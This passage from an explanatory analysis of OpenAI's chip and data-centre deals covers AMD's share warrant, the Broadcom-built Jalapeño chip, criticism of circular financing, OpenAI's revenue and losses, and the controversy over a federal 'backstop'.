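The last row shows the most realistic value for the full warrant, because OpenAI can't earn all 160 million shares unless AMD's share price reaches $600. The price could then fall before OpenAI sells.

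The warrant works like a rebate for OpenAI, which receives AMD shares for each stage of its purchases. AMD pays this rebate in new shares instead of a fixed amount of cash, so it spends no cash, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. The rebate also becomes more valuable as AMD's share price rises, and OpenAI's orders help to raise that price. OpenAI can sell the shares and spend the money on more chips.

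AMD's shareholders initially gained from the exchange. The shares rose more than 23 per cent in premarket trading on the day of the announcement, adding about $61 billion to AMD's market value. That was more than twice what the whole warrant was worth at the previous share price.

Neither company has published the price of the chips, so it is hard to know how large the rebate is as a share of OpenAI's spending, but it could be very large. AMD said it expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the partnership. If that covers all 6 GW, it is less than or about the same as the $96 billion that the warrant would be worth at a share price of $600. Meta received a similar warrant in February 2026, also for up to 6 GW. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites Reuters figures that Meta may spend up to $60 billion over five years. If OpenAI paid the same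 and earned the full warrant, its AMD shares would be worth more than the chips had cost. But $60 billion is only $10 billion per gigawatt, which seems low when a complete gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and AMD's "tens of billions" may cover only the first few years.

### AMD's first deliveries

By July 2026 AMD was in full production of its Helios servers, which combine MI450-series GPUs into one rack-sized system. It planned to ship them by the end of September, with OpenAI increasing its use through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD had begun shipping MI450 chips when it reported its third-quarter results in early November.

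Those results included a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion for the OpenAI and Meta warrants together, the first time either had affected AMD's reported earnings. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly based on its share price, so the accounting cost rises when the share price does. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, expects the quarterly revaluations to increase, according to Colliander. The charge is less than 1% of the roughly $155 billion market value of the 320 million shares that the two warrants cover.

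No warrant shares had vested by 26 September 2026, the end of the quarter, according to International Business Times. Probably none vested in the following two months, because the first OpenAI tranche requires a full gigawatt of deliveries and AMD had only just started shipping. AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when it will issue the shares.

On 16 November TensorWave, a cloud company that runs only AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW for six years under the AMD partnership, for an undisclosed price. The first part should be ready in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*. The contract covers less than 8 per cent of the partnership's 6 GW, so OpenAI will need many more similar contracts, or sites of its own, to reach the full amount before the warrant expires in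 2030.

AMD's venture arm has also invested in TensorWave. AMD therefore has a stake in a company that buys its chips and rents them to a customer that may earn AMD shares in return. Arrangements of this kind are behind the dispute over circular financing.

OpenAI might have chosen AMD without the warrant. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives probably explained some of AMD's sales, but he thought pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD may have given away more than it had to. But AMD was asking OpenAI to use its hardware at large scale for the first time, and to take on the cost and risk of adapting software for it.

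### Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI is working with Broadcom to try to rely less on chips that other companies design. OpenAI designs the accelerators and the systems around them. Broadcom helps develop them, supplies the networking that connects them and deploys the finished racks. OpenAI (2025) announced that the racks will go into its own sites and its partners' data centres.

The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, so the term sheet covered only the deployment of the racks. The schedule calls for 10 GW in about three and a half years, so OpenAI would need almost 3 GW of new capacity a year for its own chip. That is nearly as much as Oracle was delivering to all its AI customers in the summer of 2026, when its deliveries were running at an annual rate of 3.4 GW.

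A custom chip can be cheaper to run than a GPU because it handles fewer kinds of calculation. A GPU is built for many customers, so it devotes circuits and power to calculations that any one customer may not need. OpenAI knows which calculations its models perform and can design for those. If the chip does more work per watt, OpenAI can serve more users from the same gigawatt. OpenAI may also save on the purchase price, since it wouldn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, though Broadcom will want a margin of its own.

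The savings depend on ordering many chips and predicting what future models will need. Designing a chip costs a lot however many copies OpenAI makes, so a small order would make each chip expensive. A specialised chip can also lose its advantage if future models need different calculations, whereas a GPU is more general and easier to adapt.

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI took it from design to production in nine months, with help from its own models. OpenAI said early tests showed "performance per watt substantially better than current state-of-the-art". The systems company Celestica also worked on the chip, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*.

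Jalapeño is an inference chip, so OpenAI will still need other accelerators to train its models. It competes most directly with the 3 GW of Nvidia capacity that OpenAI reserved for inference in February. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño "at gigawatt scale" with data-centre partners, but it was unclear in early December 2026 whether Broadcom had installed the first racks.

The financing is also unclear. The October announcement included no investment, shares or credit from Broadcom, so OpenAI, its data-centre partners or outside lenders would have to pay for the racks. Partners that bought the racks and rented them to OpenAI would struggle to find a new tenant if OpenAI stopped paying, because few other customers would want an accelerator designed around OpenAI's models. Oracle doesn't have this risk with Nvidia chips.

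### What happens if OpenAI buys less

AMD has the clearest protection, because it hands over shares only after OpenAI's purchases reach the agreed level. Nvidia had similar protection under the letter of intent, but has since bought OpenAI shares and guaranteed part of a long lease. In exchange, it owns a stake that could gain value, whereas AMD receives only sales. Broadcom has not disclosed putting in any capital, but it also has not disclosed a minimum purchase that would protect it.

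| Supplier | What it gives | What it gets | If OpenAI buys less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30bn of investment and a guarantee of up to $105bn in Ohio | OpenAI shares, a 5 GW commitment and exclusive use of the Ohio campus for its systems | It loses sales, its shares may lose value, and it may have to pay under the guarantee if OpenAI also defaults on the lease |
| AMD | Up to 160 million of its own shares at one cent each | A binding order for 1 GW and possible orders for 5 GW more | It loses sales beyond the first gigawatt but keeps the shares tied to them |
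| Broadcom | Chip development, networking and deployment of racks | Sales of up to 10 GW of systems, at an undisclosed price | It loses sales; the companies have published no penalty |

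## Circular financing, OpenAI's ability to pay, and the "backstop" remark

Nvidia, Amazon and AMD each give OpenAI money or shares, and OpenAI spends far larger sums on their products. Critics call this circular financing. They worry that the suppliers are paying for part of their own sales, and that all of them would suffer if OpenAI ran short of money.

### The charge

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's accelerators. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of extra sales and owns shares in its customer, so in effect it has swapped chips for shares. Investors see the higher sales and bid up the chipmaker's share price, which makes its next investment easier to afford.

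The swap pays off if the customer's users eventually spend enough. If they don't, the chipmaker loses orders and its shares in the customer lose value at the same time. An ordinary supplier would lose only the orders.

In January 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told Altman that a "tangled web" of debt-based partnerships and circular spending might endanger the wider economy (Warren, 2026). She also pointed out that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so OpenAI's balance sheet showed little of the debt.

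Share prices have since fallen on bad news about OpenAI, much as the critics would expect. These falls show only that the suppliers depend on OpenAI, because losing such a large customer would also hurt a supplier that had never invested in OpenAI. AI stocks fell in October 2026 after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Technology shares fell again in Asia on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised*).

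### Which deals are circular

A rough test of the circular-financing charge is how much of a supplier's sales to OpenAI the supplier's investment could pay for. Nvidia's original plan fits the charge closely, because its investment would have covered about a third of its sales at an illustrative price of $30 billion per gigawatt. The $30 billion it actually invested would cover a fifth of its sales on 5 GW at the same price. Some of that money reaches Nvidia indirectly, because OpenAI pays rent to Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips.

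Amazon's deal was an ordinary rental until February 2026. It has since looked more circular than Nvidia's, because Amazon's planned investment equals 36 per cent of what OpenAI will spend at AWS. Amazon has agreed to invest only $15 billion of that without further conditions, which equals 11 per cent of OpenAI's AWS spending.

Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and more than $10 billion of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025 were for Microsoft services, according to RTTNews. But Microsoft started investing years before it signed the $250 billion contract, so it is harder to argue that it invested to buy that order.

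AMD's warrant makes the financing circular only after the first gigawatt of chips, which OpenAI or a cloud partner has to pay for with other money. If OpenAI then sells its AMD shares to buy more chips, AMD's other shareholders are in effect paying for part of AMD's sales.

Oracle and Broadcom announced no investment in OpenAI with their deals. Oracle could still lose a lot of money because it has borrowed heavily to serve one customer. Critics often equate this risk with circular financing, but Oracle would face it even if no supplier had invested in OpenAI.

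### The telecom precedent

In the late 1990s, makers of telecom equipment lent money to new phone and internet companies to buy more equipment. In 1998, Lucent, one of the largest American manufacturers, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young wireless broadband company. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million it had collected from Winstar four months before the bankruptcy. The court found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need, which raised Lucent's reported sales.

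Nvidia's investment differs from Lucent's loan because OpenAI doesn't have to pay it back. That makes OpenAI less likely to go bankrupt, but if it did, Nvidia would probably recover less than a lender would, because lenders get their money before shareholders. The Ohio guarantee is closer to what Lucent did, because Nvidia has taken on part of the risk that its customer can't pay. Nvidia's maximum liability of $105 billion is about fifty times Winstar's credit line, before adjusting for inflation.

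The bigger difference is that OpenAI seems to need the equipment. Altman argued in November 2025 that OpenAI was already limiting usage and delaying features for lack of compute, and that having too little was a bigger risk than having too much (CIOL, 2025). Oracle's customers were using nearly all of its GPUs in September 2026, which supports his argument. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed, calling the new data centres "speculative infrastructure" without real demand (quoted in Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume*).

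Branch was wrong about usage, but busy data centres don't prove that users will cover the cost. Most of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were paying nothing in October 2025, according to Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strong third quarter in 2026 came after "aggressive price cuts". Demand exceeds supply at today's prices, but investors are subsidising those prices.

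Nvidia's defenders can also argue that its money was too little to create the demand, since even the full $100 billion would have covered only a fifth of the cost of 10 GW. Warren's claim that Nvidia would fund the purchase "in large part" is therefore exaggerated. But the other four-fifths would still have to come from other sources.

### What OpenAI earns and what it has to pay

OpenAI's revenue has grown very quickly, but its losses have grown too.

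| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $13bn | $20.9bn | Full operating loss |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7bn | $9.3bn | Full operating loss |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | Adjusted, excluding share-based pay |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $10.9bn | Adjusted, excluding share-based pay |

The last two rows come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), share-based pay was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, which brings the full loss to $13.5 billion. But OpenAI's adjusted loss fell relative to revenue, from $1.50 for every dollar in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

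OpenAI also loses less cash than these figures imply. It used $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, well under half of its operating loss, and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities (The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*). Its 2025 net loss of about $39 billion is a particularly poor guide to how much cash it uses. Most of the increase over 2024 came from a non-cash charge linked to its old corporate structure, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

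Still, $73 billion is small compared with the bills to come. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, so it would use up that much cash in about 15 months. Spread evenly over eight years, Altman's $1.4 trillion comes to $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion when Altman gave that total. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), but this was about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below OpenAI's target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to the company's newest model. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

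Two flat months are weak evidence about the next four years. If revenue stays at the November rate through December, OpenAI will still take in about $35 billion in 2026, more than the $30 billion it expected in late 2025, according to figures Warren cites.

Its later targets are much more demanding. To reach the $280 billion it forecasts for 2030, OpenAI would have to grow by about 68 per cent a year for four years. At that rate it would take in about $640 billion from 2026 to 2030. Compute and infrastructure would cost $856 billion over the same period, according to the company presentation from July. OpenAI would therefore be about $215 billion short even if it spent all its revenue on compute. If revenue reached only $200 billion in 2030, its earlier target, the gap would be more than $350 billion.

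Warren estimates a shortfall of up to $300 billion through 2033. She assumes revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, totaling $1.1 trillion, and subtracts that from the $1.4 trillion. Her estimate is too high insofar as it leaves out revenue before 2028 and any growth after 2029, but too low insofar as it assumes, as my own figures do, that all revenue can go to compute.

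OpenAI never expected to pay for all these deals from revenue. In 2025 it projected that its 2028 operating loss would be about three-quarters of that year's revenue (Fortune, 2025), and it didn't expect a profit until 2030. So it needs investors or lenders to cover several more years of losses. A gap of $215 billion is about twice its record $110 billion funding round in February 2026.

Raising that much may be getting harder. In November 2026 OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, but it had put off a stock market listing until 2027. By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering its target, according to Landymore, citing the Financial Times.

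OpenAI could also spend less. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that it could break even by "pulling back on investment". Warren asked whether she meant deals that OpenAI had already signed or only future ones. The answer matters to suppliers because cuts to signed deals could leave Oracle, for example, with empty data centres.

### The "backstop" remark

A backstop here is a federal promise to cover lenders' losses if a borrower can't pay. OpenAI had raised the subject of government support months before Friar used the word. In a March 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it recommended tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure.

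On 17 October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear power plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", as in past financial crises, but that he didn't want it "writing our insurance policies" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Cowen had asked about accidents, not unpaid loans, though Altman himself brought up financial crises. Press reports that left out the subject of Cowen's question made the remark sound more like a request for a bailout.

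Ten days later, OpenAI sent the science office a second submission, in which it asked for a wider tax credit and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers. The submission was public but drew little attention until the following week.

On 5 November, the day Cowen released the interview, Friar spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference. She said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said, "Exactly." She also said that nothing was in the works, according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025).

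She corrected herself that night, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The remark seems to have been more than a poor choice of one word, because she had also explained how a guarantee would help. But she may have been describing an idea she liked rather than a request OpenAI had made.

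Altman went further on 6 November, writing that OpenAI did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres and that if it failed, other companies should take over its customers. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories, but it had not formally applied for any, according to Republic World (2025).

The administration quickly rejected the idea. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The next day, unnamed officials said a backstop was "not on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

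Warren wrote to Sacks and the head of the science office on 18 November, asking what support they planned and whom they had met. The White House didn't reply, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026 and asked for a reply by 13 February. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

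### How a guarantee would work

Friar said a government guarantee could make OpenAI's loans cheaper and larger. To illustrate with made-up but plausible terms, lenders might offer $6 billion at 9 per cent interest towards a $10 billion order of accelerators, because OpenAI could fail and chips lose value quickly. Shareholders would have to provide the other $4 billion. If the government promised to cover the lenders' losses, they might offer $9 billion at 5 per cent. The yearly interest would fall from $540 million to $450 million, even though the loan would be 50 per cent larger, and shareholders would have to provide only $1 billion.

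The guarantee shifts losses to taxpayers without making the project safer. Suppose OpenAI stops paying before it has repaid any of the loan, and the chips sell for $3 billion, leaving a loss of $7 billion. Without the guarantee, shareholders lose $4 billion and lenders lose $3 billion. With it, shareholders lose $1 billion and taxpayers lose $6 billion. The government could charge a fee for taking this risk, but a fee high enough to cover its expected losses would use up much of the saving.

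Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is a private version of the backstop Friar had talked about, although hers was for chips, which Nvidia's doesn't cover. The potential loss falls on Nvidia's shareholders, who stand to gain from the project, instead of on taxpayers.

### What OpenAI asked the government for

Much of the argument in November 2025 confused different kinds of support.

| Support | Who would benefit directly | OpenAI's position |
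|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantees for OpenAI's data centres | OpenAI, its partners and their lenders | Friar endorsed the idea, then withdrew it; Altman rejected it |
| Grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers | Makers of grid equipment, chip materials and other parts | Requested on 27 October |
| Tax credits for AI servers and data centres | Server makers and data-centre owners | Requested on 27 October |
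| Government-owned compute | The government, which would keep the profits | Altman suggested it on 6 November |

Some critics, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, thought the October submission contradicted Altman's denial. Altman replied that its proposals were for the whole sector, not OpenAI (The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025)). He was right that the submission doesn't ask for guarantees on OpenAI's data centres. It proposed guarantees for manufacturers. Warren's first letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, wrongly describes these as support for OpenAI's data-centre investments.

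The tax credit is better evidence that OpenAI wanted public money. OpenAI asked the US government to extend an existing 35 per cent credit for chip factories to AI data centres (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). If the full $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion. OpenAI didn't specify in its submission which costs should count, so the figure could be much lower. But taxpayers would pay for the credit even if every project succeeded, whereas they pay for a guarantee only when a borrower defaults.

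### Would OpenAI be too big to fail?

Governments rescue banks because one bank's failure can quickly spread to others and cut off people's savings and payments. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argues that technology companies are different because, if OpenAI failed, its staff would take their skills to other companies. Sacks similarly said that the US had at least five companies building leading models, and that others would replace any that failed.

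Events in 2026 have strengthened this argument by showing that OpenAI's customers would have an alternative. Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter, against OpenAI's $10 billion, though Anthropic counts a larger share of sales through cloud partners as revenue than OpenAI does.

OpenAI's failure might hurt its creditors more than its users. Rivals could take over its data centres, but probably at lower rents, so the pressure for a rescue would come more from OpenAI's suppliers and their lenders than from its users. Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, told Quartz he saw OpenAI making deals with so many partners "that they won't want OpenAI to fail".

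Shareholders in large companies would bear most of those losses first, which is a good reason to expect the government could let OpenAI fail. The case for a rescue would be stronger if heavily indebted data-centre owners defaulted together and their lenders cut off credit to other businesses. There could also be a political reason for a rescue. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks government support follows naturally from treating the AI race with China as a matter of national survival. Refusing a rescue in 2025 was easy for the administration because OpenAI was not about to fail.
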